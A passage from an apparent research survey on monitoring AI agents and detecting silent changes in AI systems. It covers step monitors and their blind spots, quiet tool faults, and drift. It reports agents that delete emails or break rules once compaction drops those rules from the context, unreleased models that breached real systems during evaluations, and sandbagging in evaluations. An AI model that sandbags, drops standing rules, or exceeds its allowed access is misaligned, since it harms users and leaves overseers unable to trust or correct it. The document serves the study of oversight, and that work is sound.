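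Prinster and colleagues later corrected their main theorem, which had left out a condition on how cases may depend on earlier ones. In their three-case counterexample, each p-value is uniformly distributed on its own, but the second helps to predict the third. A gambler could profit from that even though the null hypothesis is true. The correction does not affect their experiments.

The choice of score also determines which shifts a martingale can detect. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, simulated two related variables and scored each case by how well one fitted the prediction from the other. When both averages moved from 0 to 2, the martingale's wealth passed 10²⁵⁵. When they moved much further, to 20 and 10, it did not grow, because the relation between the variables had not changed. The predictions were as accurate as before, so someone concerned only with harm would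 have wanted no alarm, but detecting the shift would have required a second score that measures the inputs.

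## Watching an agent while it works

An agent may take dozens of steps on one task, and each step produces some text, a tool call, a result and a response time. A monitor that follows these steps can raise an alarm in time to stop the run, whereas tests that depend on correct labels often have to wait weeks for those labels.

An agent also resembles a controlled process, with the conversation and any saved memory as its state and the tool results as its feedback. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes a closed loop in which the harness is the controller because it receives each result, updates the state and selects which part of the state to pass to the model. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) treats the model as the controller instead. Either way, the harness is a good place for the instruments because everything between the model and its tools passes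 through it.

Unlike a motor, an agent has no single correct next step. For example, it can often read two files in either order and still do the job properly. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, therefore define drift as starting at the first step where a run no longer fits any acceptable run. Nobody can list every acceptable run for a realistic task, so a monitor has to rely on a statistical description of healthy runs.

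### A residual for every step

Dubey (2026) built a monitor of this kind in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. Its basic version turns each step into 43 numbers, grouped into three channels. The first channel has 32 numbers calculated from the letter sequences in the step's text. The second has four that summarise how improbable the model's chosen tokens were. The third has seven that describe the action, including its type, the response time, the length of the output and whether there was an error.

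The nominal model is an echo-state network, a network with fixed random connections that mixes each new step into a fading memory of earlier ones. Dubey fits only its last layer, which predicts the next step, and uses healthy runs alone to do so. For one channel, the calculation is

```
memory(t)  = (1 − α) × memory(t−1) + α × tanh(W × memory(t−1) + V × x(t))
prediction = A × [memory(t), x(t), 1]
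surprise   = largest value of ((prediction − actual) / σ)² in the channel
```

Here x(t) is the list of numbers for the current step, W and V are the random connections, A is the fitted layer, α sets how quickly the memory fades, and σ is the usual size of the prediction error in healthy runs. Suppose the network predicts an output of 200 words, σ is 40 words, and the agent writes 320. The error is three times its usual size, so the surprise is at least 9. The monitor averages the surprise over several random networks.

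Healthy runs also contain odd steps, so a CUSUM for each channel adds up the surprise over time. The monitor compares the largest of the three sums with a threshold. Averaging all 43 numbers instead would dilute a change that affected only the four based on token probabilities. Dubey sets the threshold using a second group of healthy runs, only 5% of which ever exceed it.

Fitting the echo-state network takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 for a common type of fully trained network, and processing a step takes less than a millisecond. In tests on simulated step data, the separate CUSUMs contributed more than the choice of network, and the fully trained network did better than the echo-state network when both used separate CUSUMs.

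### Which failures the monitor catches

Dubey collected 2,823 runs, most of them from small open-weight models (Qwen 2.5 with 3 or 7 billion weights and Llama 3.1 8B) and some from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models are much weaker than those behind the leading agents of late 2026, which may fail differently. Dubey reports in one place that 770 runs used real tools and in another that all of them did. The paper's list of limitations includes mock tools, which suggests that the lower figure is right.

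In the main tests, Dubey caused the failures deliberately, so the step at which each one began was known. The detection rates varied widely across nine datasets:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Looping | The agent keeps repeating itself | 48% to 100% |
| Tool cascade | Tool errors pile up | 17% to 100%, and at least 55% on seven of nine datasets |
| Goal drift | The agent abruptly leaves its task | 66% to 86% on four of five datasets |
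| Malformed result | A tool returns garbled data | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document | A search returns irrelevant material | 0% to 20% |

The monitor detects changes in the agent's behaviour well but often misses changes in the material it works with. An agent that receives the wrong document may read it, summarise it and finish in the usual number of steps. Dubey added nine measurements of the tool results, such as how well a result matched the query, and the detection rate for corrupted content rose from 27% to 58%. Detection of the other failures also improved slightly. The monitor still detected almost no slow goal drift, because each step was predictable from the one before.

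The monitor's memory helps more when a failure lasts longer. Dubey compared the monitor with a simpler one that measures how unusual each step is by itself. When the run continued for at least nine steps after the failure began, the detection rate was 40 percentage points higher with memory. When three steps or fewer remained, it was nine points higher. In a collection of other researchers' agent runs, 61% of failures ended within three steps, and the monitor detected only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

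The description of healthy behavior also fits only the model it was calibrated on. Dubey calibrated the monitor on Qwen 7B and then applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools. Its AUC fell to 0.527, where 0.5 is guessing, and it raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUC to 0.885. If a provider silently replaced the model, the operator would therefore probably get many false alarms. These would reveal the replacement, but the monitor would be useless for telling good runs from bad ones until someone recalibrated it on new runs they had confirmed were healthy.

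Failures that nobody had caused on purpose were the hardest test. Thirty runs at a high temperature produced 11 of them: seven in which the agent stopped without finishing, three invented counts and one answer that blended in unsupported material. The monitors caught one of the three invented counts. Their AUCs were between 0.31 and 0.42, so they usually gave healthy runs higher scores than failed ones. With only 11 failures, this could be bad luck, but it gives no reason to think the monitors beat chance. Even after Dubey recalibrated them at the same temperature, they raised an alarm on 36% of healthy runs.

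A second language model can also judge the agent's steps. On a labelled sample, a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 55% of failures and raised false alarms on 5% of healthy cases. It caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of cases with corrupted content. The monitor caught every corrupted-content case in the same dataset, so it makes sense to combine the two. Dubey estimated in simulation that calling the judge only when the monitor flagged a possible failure would retain 82% of the detections made by judging every step, with 8% of the calls. That estimate assumed the judge caught 90% of failures, and the share retained fell to 43% when the measured rates were used.

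### Checks that need no healthy record

The most reliable alarms came from checks that do not model the agent at all. Many of the tasks required the agent to look up amounts and state a total, so Dubey had a program recompute it:

```
residual = total the agent states − total recomputed from the tool results
```

This is close to the relation between speed and acceleration in Chow's example. The residual is zero whenever the agent adds correctly, whichever model it uses and however it reaches the answer. Nobody has to collect healthy runs, and the check still works when the model changes. A second check tests whether the agent made every tool call the task requires.

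| | Check of totals | Statistical monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught at the usual temperature | 60% | 54% |
| False alarms at the usual temperature | 0 of 63 healthy runs | 11 of 63 healthy runs (17%) |
| Failures caught at a high temperature | 65% | 40% |
| False alarms at the high temperature | 0 of 38 healthy runs | 6 of 38 healthy runs (16%) |

Adding the check for required calls raised the share of failures caught to 96% at both temperatures. The comparison favours the checks, however, because Dubey wrote them after inspecting failures in the runs at the usual temperature. On 120 later runs with new tasks and unchanged checks, the check of totals caught 54% of failures, and both checks together caught 93%. The checks raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. On the same tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, the checks caught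 all 110 failures and raised no alarms in the ten healthy runs.

Recomputing totals catches about the same share of failures as the monitor, so the main advantage of these checks is that they raise no false alarms. Their main weakness is that someone has to know beforehand what a correct run must contain, which is easy for an expense report but hard for a request to improve a program's design.

The check of totals also assumes that the tool results are correct. If a price of $54 comes back as $45, the agent and the checking program will use the same wrong price and their totals will agree, like the F-8's two Mach meters. A third check tests whether each result has a form that the tool can return. It raised no alarm in 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the runs with corrupted context, nearly always within one step. A wrong price in the correct format would pass this check too, so detecting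 it requires an independent source for the price.

### Going back and trying again

An alarm during a run is useful only if something happens as a result. Dubey took 55 runs with wrong answers, returned each to its last fact-gathering step and let the agent continue from there with different kinds of help:

| What the agent received after the rollback | Runs repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
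| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The name of the check that had failed | 45% |
| The details of the error, often with the correct total | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

A plain retry repaired 16%, so only the improvement beyond that is due to the help. After a correction for testing several kinds of help, only naming the failed check was clearly better than a plain retry. Surprisingly, supplying the correct total did no better, but the differences among the more successful kinds of help are small enough to be due to chance. Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the share of successful tasks from 52% to 73%. It spoiled no correct runs, because the checks had flagged none of them.

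Retrying worked less well when the fault was outside the agent. In 25 live runs with deliberately introduced failures, a retry fixed four of the five cases of goal drift but none of the other failures. If a tool is broken, the agent will fetch the same bad result again. An alarm can still save time by stopping loops early, which ended those runs after ten steps instead of 30.

Rolling back the conversation does not undo what the agent has already done. El Hamraoui and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the agent only read things and went wrong by chance, returning to an earlier message is enough. If it read a misleading document that is still there, it also needs a warning, or it may make the same mistake again. If it changed something, such as by sending money or deleting a message, someone also has to repair the effects. Their system hands the case to a person as soon as it finds such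 a change during the drift. The system needs a separate detector to estimate where the drift began. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's environment along with its context, which works for files in a sandbox but cannot recall an email that has been sent.

Milder corrections are possible while the agent is still running. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes LivePlan, which watches for signs such as stagnation, repetition and switching back and forth between approaches. These signs appeared in 86% of unmonitored runs on SWE-bench Pro, a standard set of programming tasks, and in 78% on SWE-bench Verified. Stopping every run that showed one would stop most runs, so the signs are better used to prompt a small correction than to raise an alarm.

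### Loud and quiet tool failures

An agent that checks its own tool results might make some of this monitoring unnecessary. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested how well agents do this by inserting faults into 24 multi-step tasks in areas such as file management, share trading and travel booking. The six models tested were a reasoning and a non-reasoning model from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and excluded those in which the planned fault never occurred, leaving 1,694.

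Each faulty trial had one fault, after which the tools worked normally again. Three kinds of fault were loud, meaning the agent received an error message because the tool timed out, was no longer available or rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it. In the fourth kind, which was quiet, the call succeeded but the agent received a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was 20% to 60% off or a list missing one item. The real state of the environment stayed correct.

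A separate language model then read the tool result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model was not told whether there was a fault. Its verdicts matched a person's in 86% of the trials that both judged. An agent that recognised the problem but wrote nothing about it would count as having missed it.

| Fault | Treated as a problem | Reached the same end state as a clean run | Extra steps |
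|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Overall, agents treated loud faults (error messages) as a problem in 91.3% of trials and quiet ones (wrong values) in 58.8%. The second figure overstates how often they detected quiet faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which the call had worked. If they would have reported a problem in 26.8% of the faulty trials anyway, a wrong value alerted them in only about 44% of the remaining trials, while an error message alerted them in about 88%.

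The end states are harder to interpret because two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Kraishan therefore used that figure as the baseline instead of 100%. Only the missing tool clearly lowered the rate of agreement. The wrong values appear harmless by this measure, but they often affected what the agent told the user and not what it did to the environment. A monitor that compared only end states would miss most of that harm.

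The reasoning models treated faults as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary models from the same families. But they changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and the two groups recovered about equally well. The comparison covered only three pairs of models, with the clearest difference in the Qwen pair, so it does not establish a general weakness of reasoning models. The results do suggest testing directly how a model handles faults before relying on its reasoning to catch them.

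After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12% to 22% of trials, almost always with different arguments. They repeated the exact call in fewer than 2% of trials, so a loop detector that checks only for identical calls would miss most of these runs. Detecting the fault was only weakly linked to recovering from it. When Kraishan controlled for the type of fault, agents that treated the fault as a problem recovered somewhat more often, but the link was no longer statistically clear after also controlling for the model.

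Kraishan repeated the trials for the two Claude models with an added instruction to check briefly whether each result was as expected. The models detected 60.6% of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Earlier research found that a short warning helped when models were asked to judge a single result, so the difficulty may be remembering to check during a longer task.

These tests used simulated services and faults chosen by the researcher, so the percentages do not measure how often real tools mislead agents. The gap in results between loud and quiet faults is more informative because both kinds occurred in the same tasks. The step monitor did worst on corrupted content, which is also a quiet fault, so an operator who relies on the agent to catch what the monitor misses may find that the agent misses it too.

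### Drift over long sessions

An agent may fail without any single bad step, by drifting from its task little by little. The most dramatic figures on this come from a simulation of 847 workflows in *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), which reports detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions and a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%. The correct answers also came from the simulation's own settings, so the figures follow from its assumptions and are no evidence of how quickly real agents drift. The comparison is also partly circular, because the index that identifies drifting systems includes how often people have to intervene, and frequent intervention is then listed among the consequences of drift.

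Drift looks less dramatic in records of actual conversations. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 sessions with an assistant for older adults and found drift in 455 of the assistant's 4,338 turns, or about 10%. In five of the six types of session, drift was rare at the start and most common in the later middle. It probably depends on the content of the conversation as well as its length, because drift that simply built up with length should have peaked at the end.

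*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracked a stability index for an agent in production. Most of the movement in the index occurred between test batches with no recorded software release between them. The agent may have changed gradually, or someone may have edited a prompt or setting that the release log does not cover. The paper therefore describes the movement only as unexplained by the log.

Experiments can separate the possible causes better, though in artificial settings. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models in a simulated stock-trading task kept to their goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over a conversation in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often drifted too. The fault was in the state the models received, so testing them in a fresh session would not have revealed it.

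*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents become less likely to obey prohibitions as a conversation grows, but keep following instructions to do something. One possible explanation is that a rule given in the second turn competes with everything added since. Another is that following a positive instruction leaves examples in the conversation for the agent to imitate, while obeying a prohibition leaves none. The experiment could not fully separate the two explanations.

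### Rules lost in compaction

The best-supported cause of drift is compaction, the summarising step that the Codex team had linked to worse performance. The summary usually keeps the task and its progress, but it may drop a standing rule about how to do the task. In February 2026 an alignment director at Meta reported that an agent called OpenClaw had started deleting the director's email despite being told to confirm before acting.

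Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, built a test from that incident. They told an agent to suggest emails to delete, but to delete nothing until the user gave permission. The agent followed this rule in all 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. When the user told it to continue after compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the rule. When the user repeated the rule after compaction, the number fell to 13.

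In *Governance Decay*, Shiyang Chen (2026) tested seven models on tasks with a rule such as not sending email outside the company. No model broke the rule when it had the full conversation. After compaction, which replaced the conversation with a summary, the models broke it in 30% of trials. In a check of five of the models, the rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it did not. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1, for example, broke the rule in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

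*The Missing Boundary* (2026) confirms that the problem is the loss of the rules, not the shortening itself. Agents broke the rules 87% of the time when their summary omitted them, and never when their summary kept them.

Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) compressed 20 real sets of agent instructions with Claude Code's compaction prompt. About 53% of the safety rules survived one round and 10% survived five. The test was severe because each round halved the text, leaving about a thirtieth of it after five. The researchers also cut off any summary that was too long before counting its rules.

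These experiments used real models, so they are much better evidence than a simulation of agents, but their tools and conversations were mostly artificial. Shiyang Chen read the agents' tool calls but never carried them out, and Wang and colleagues made many of their long conversations by joining shorter ones. Compaction also often lost rules in more natural material. No method kept more than 28.6% of 126 rules that were already part of real programming requests.

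The mechanism is therefore well established, but the rates depend heavily on the set-up. In Shiyang Chen's experiments, the share of rules broken after compaction ranged from 0% to 59% across models, and a tighter word limit for the summary generally raised it. Rules in the system prompt were safe because the harness did not compress it. Rules against things that models already refuse to do, such as revealing personal data, were also affected much less. An operator cannot assume that the 30% failure rate from one experiment applies to their own product.

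*Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect an error in a summary from the summary alone. A monitor needs a separate copy of what the summary should contain. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and keep a list of standing rules, which preserved more than 90% of them. In Shiyang Chen's tests, reinserting the rules word for word after each compaction brought violations back to 0% and used about 47 tokens. An operator can also check each new summary against such a list. Any missing rule is a residual that the operator can detect before the agent takes its next step.

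Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, propose a more general version of this comparison. This test checks whether what one turn returns reaches the next, after allowing for deliberate changes such as compaction. Claude Code would have failed it during the caching bug, because the model's earlier reasoning kept disappearing between turns. The test requires one record of what a turn returned and another of what the next turn received. Hafez and colleagues studied conversations with only one record each and no known faults, so the test's detection rate is still unknown.

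The choice of which steps to record can matter as much as the test. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) put an agent under pressure while it selected people to contact for a business. In all 15 runs, the agent made at least one search that ignored a limit on whom it could include, but it contacted someone outside that limit in only two. A monitor that recorded only the messages sent would have found a problem in those two runs, while one that recorded the searches would have found a problem in all 15. Alarms on the searches would have come early enough to prevent both violations, but they would also have gone off in the 13 runs where the agent contacted nobody outside the limit.

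## When a system becomes more or less capable

Even a monitor that records every step of an agent records only what the agent does, so the records can stay the same when the system gains or loses an ability that nobody uses. People often use "performance" for three different things: what a system can do, what it tends to do, and how it scores on a test.

### Ability, inclination and score

An ability is something a system can do when people elicit it well. Inclination, which safety researchers usually call propensity, is how readily the system does it in ordinary use. A score is the result of one particular test, and it depends on both of these and on the marking. Roughly,

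```
score = chance that it tries
        × chance that it succeeds when it tries
        × chance that the test counts the success
```

Suppose a system tries 90% of the tasks on a test, succeeds at 60% of those, and receives credit for every success. It scores 54%. If the score later falls to 45%, the system may be trying only 75% of the tasks, or succeeding at only 50% of the ones it tries. A reworded request might restore the old score in the first case, but probably not in the second.

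### An ability nobody uses

An assistant that answers a shop's customer emails might get an update that lets it read Kurrent, an old style of German handwriting, and changes nothing else. If no customer ever sends a letter in Kurrent, the old and new versions give each possible reply to every email with the same probability, so a monitor that uses only the shop's records can't tell them apart, however long it runs. Nor could it detect a later update that removed the ability.

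Real updates are rarely so tidy, so the log probability test described earlier might well show that the model had changed, but not that it could now read Kurrent.

Requests that call for an ability don't always reveal that it has changed. Suppose a model becomes able to break into a well-protected network, but it refuses requests to do so in the same words as before. The refusal hides the new ability, and a tester has to get past it to detect the change.

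### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

It can be hard to tell a change in ability from a change in inclination, even when a score changes a lot. In the summer of 2023, many people who used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, were convinced it had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to confirm this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the model's March and June versions. In the first version of the paper, they asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. It was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, figures that Scientific American repeated in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

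All 500 numbers in the original paper's test were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" would score zero, though neither could do any mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor also tested the models on 500 composite numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology). They found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that the default answer had changed and that the original paper contained no evidence of lost ability.

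Chen and colleagues then revised the paper, adding 500 composite numbers of their own. The fall in GPT-4's accuracy shrank from 95 points to 33:

| GPT-4 version | Primes right | Composites right | All 1,000 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | about 70% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

(The 70% follows from the other two March figures, if the result for primes stayed the same in the revision.) If a model only guesses, its percentages in the first two columns add up to about 100. The June figures do, but the March figures add up to 168, so the March version could tell some composites from primes.

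The two groups disagree partly because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, of which about 95% have such a factor and 67% end in an even digit or a 5. So the March version could have scored close to 70% by checking the last digit and otherwise answering "prime". The few printed examples are consistent with this, since the March version correctly rejected 16450 and 9175 but incorrectly wrote that 4323 is not divisible by 3.

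The June version did not do even that much, apparently because it no longer worked through the question. When prompted to think step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote four, the length of "[No]". Asking for steps raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% but made almost no difference to the June version's.

The results of a second task in the revised paper are harder to explain by a default answer. The models had to count the "happy numbers" in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. The June version nearly always answered 0 or 1, so its accuracy was roughly what a fixed guess would score, and the March version must have been working out some of the answers. Here too the June version skipped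 the steps, and its answers shrank from about 2,160 characters to ten.

So GPT-4 had become much less likely to write out its working, which lowered its scores. The tests do not show whether it still could. To establish that it could not, someone would have had to try other ways of getting the June version to write out its steps and find that it still failed. On a programming test, the June version also put extra text around its code, and according to Narayanan and Kapoor the test counted this as a failure without checking whether the code was correct.

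The same study also found that GPT-3.5, an older model, improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the prime-number questions. In March it tended to write "No" first and reason afterwards, sometimes to the opposite conclusion. By June it reasoned before answering, and much of the gain may have come from this change in order.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected abilities to be stable in general because models acquired them in pre-training, which was too expensive to repeat, while the cheaper fine-tuning that followed mostly changed behaviour. This argument is much weaker now. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. But Narayanan and Kapoor were right that a change in behaviour can do as much damage as lost ability. A business whose prompts stop working gains little from knowing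 that some other prompt would still work.

### New abilities with the same weights

A system's abilities can also change when nobody trains the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

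| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The adapted harness raised the OpenAI model's best score by about 37 points without any change to the model. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for agents, saw a similar effect with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The model scored 99.95% in the Strands harness, compared with its listed score of 30.16%.

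Whether memory gave Astra a new ability or elicited one that the standard harness had missed depends on whether "the system" means the weights or the whole product. For people who rely on the product or worry about what it might do, the whole product is what matters. A developer who switches on memory for an existing model may have changed its abilities a great deal without any training.

Some of the change can come from the model's own work. In a third harness, Astra could run code, and it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for finding a path, combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what it observed. The difference between the two is a residual, which the agent computed for its own use. It also kept notes on the rules in its own compact notation. This is a form of continual learning, meaning improvement through experience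 after training, but the model stores what it learns in files instead of weights.

In these tests Astra built its tools game by game, so the results do not show how much an agent would gain from keeping them for months. But if an operator lets an agent keep its disk, the agent may be able to do things in December that it could not do in June, with the same weights and prompt. Neither a release log nor a test of the weights alone would show the difference.

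### Why gains go unnoticed

Most alarms are set to detect decline. If the model in the earlier CUSUM example began to score 76 instead of 70, the sum would stay at zero and the monitor would never raise an alarm. A second sum that counted points above 70 would typically raise one in two days. Running both would about double the false alarms, from one every 340 days to one every 170, so an operator who cares only about quality has little reason to add the second sum.

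User complaints prompted the investigations of Claude Code and Codex, but they don't help detect gains in capability. Hardly anyone reports that an assistant has become better at chemistry, and people who discover that it can now do something forbidden have a reason to keep quiet.

Tests also become less sensitive to improvement as scores approach 100%. Suppose an update triples a model's odds of solving each task. If the model used to solve half the tasks on a test, its score rises from 50% to 75%, and about 43 tasks per version are enough to detect the change at the error rates used earlier. If it already solved 98%, its score rises to only 99.3%, and detecting the change takes about 930 tasks per version. Astra's results show the same effect. Going from no reasoning to the maximum added 27.5 points in the standard harness but only 1.9 in the adapted one. Someone who tracked only the adapted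 score would hardly have noticed a large change in the effort setting.

It helps to track a measure that can still improve after a system has solved every game, such as ARC Prize's count of the actions a player needs. In the adapted harness at maximum effort, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median person who completed it. Time and cost per task work in much the same way, although they also fall when a provider buys faster chips.

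### What regular elicitation adds

The direct way to find an unused ability is to ask the model to use it, with as much help as a determined user would give it. This is active diagnosis again, with a task in place of the test voltage. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests a model at its highest settings, in the best available harness, and in a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI runs automated tests first. If the model scores above a preset threshold or the results are unclear, the company can call for slower work, such as attempts by human experts.

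Such tests can find capabilities that ordinary use has not yet revealed. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the higher of the company's two thresholds. After further evaluations it concluded that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the rating as an ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, "with the right tools and access", so the rating applies to the model and its tools together.

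Success in such a test is strong evidence of an ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing. In the published history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the tester takes the best of several attempts. This can matter a lot, because if each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 92%. Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model.

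The system may also hold back in an evaluation and do worse than it would under real conditions, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's policy is to find an elicitation method that overcomes this or else assume a cautious upper bound on the system's capability. Giving the system more attempts won't help if it holds back in all of them.

Better elicitation can also be mistaken for a better model. Suppose a model scores 40% in January and its successor scores 60% in July, but the testers improved their harness in between. If the January model scores 58% in the July harness, the new weights account for only two of the 20 points. The testers can make this comparison only if they kept the January model. They also have to test the system in its current state, with its saved notes and tools, because a fresh copy of a long-running agent may lack the ability they are looking for.

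The tests themselves can do harm because they combine a capable model with tools and lowered safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic then found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, which slows testing at least for a while. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), many tasks involving Astra were still on hold on August 18 until they could meet the new standard, though the company was giving priority to safety work.

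### What makes a developer test again

In 2023, Anthropic published the first company framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI models, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI has both a Preparedness Framework, which it began to rewrite in August 2026, and a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. Anthropic's current framework is version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

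In the EU, companies can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and their colleagues led the work on its safety chapter, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The Commission could begin enforcing the underlying duties on August 2, 2026, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

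These documents contain three kinds of trigger for a new test or risk analysis:

| Document | A date | Something the company does, or an incident | A judgement that something has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Periodic deeper tests | A new frontier model, access to fine-tuning, release of weights, significant new features | An update with an unexpectedly large gain |
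| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | A decision every six months on whether to update the report on its most capable models | An updated model, riskier uses or integrations, a serious incident | Reason to believe that the risk has changed materially |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | A risk report every three to six months | Public release of a model it judges significantly more capable | A finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks |
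| *Code of Practice* | A review of the company's framework at least every 12 months, and light tests at set times | Changes in computing power, user access or what the model can act on, and serious incidents | Materially changed capabilities or propensities |

The last column is of little use against a silent change, because a company has no "reason to believe" that a system has changed if the change leaves no trace in ordinary use. Even for a public release, Anthropic does a separate analysis only if it has already judged the model to be significantly more capable.

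The middle column works better, because a developer can know about a change that is silent to users. If OpenAI put new weights behind an old name, releasing the updated model could lead to a light test, though under the framework the company only "may" run such tests "from time to time". A new memory feature could count as a significant new feature or a riskier integration, provided someone recognised that it mattered. Nothing in that column covers an agent that has slowly built up its own tools. OpenAI might notice a much better harness if an outside company published it, because OpenAI has undertaken to follow new elicitation techniques and reassess its tests as needed, but it would not notice one that stayed private.

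That leaves the calendar. If a company tests every T months and each test finds the new ability with probability p, independently of the others, the average delay between the change and its discovery is

```
T × (1/p − 1/2)
```

With a perfect test every six months, the average delay between a system gaining an ability and a test finding it is three months. If each test has only a 50% chance of finding the ability, the average delay is nine months. Repeated tests that share a weakness, such as a poor harness, may never find it. Testing more often shortens the delay only if the quality of the tests holds up. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

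A scheduled date also has to lead to a test. OpenAI considers its six-monthly update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". The company can know that only by measuring them again, but the framework does not explicitly require new measurements for this decision.

Most losses of ability fall outside these documents, which deal with severe harm. None of the triggers would have applied to the decline of Claude Code. A loss does count if it weakens a safeguard. Under the Code of Practice, one reason for a new review is that safety measures have become materially less effective.

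The EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, cover ordinary decline more fully. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. A system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified beforehand do not count as substantial modifications.

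A change can meet this definition before anyone notices it. A bug like the one in Claude Code's cache could in principle amount to a substantial modification of a hiring tool on the day it shipped, weeks before the provider knew of it. A law that the firm Cooley dates to July 24, 2026 postponed these duties, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new deadlines as December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. Once the duties apply, data from normal operation may reveal that a hiring tool has become less accurate, but they will not reveal an ability that no employer has tried to use.

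## Whether a system can notice its own change

Full evaluations take time and people, so it would be convenient if an AI system could report its own changes between tests. However, a clean self-report is weak evidence that the system is healthy, because the check runs on the same parts it is supposed to check. A change that harms the system's work can harm the check in the same way.

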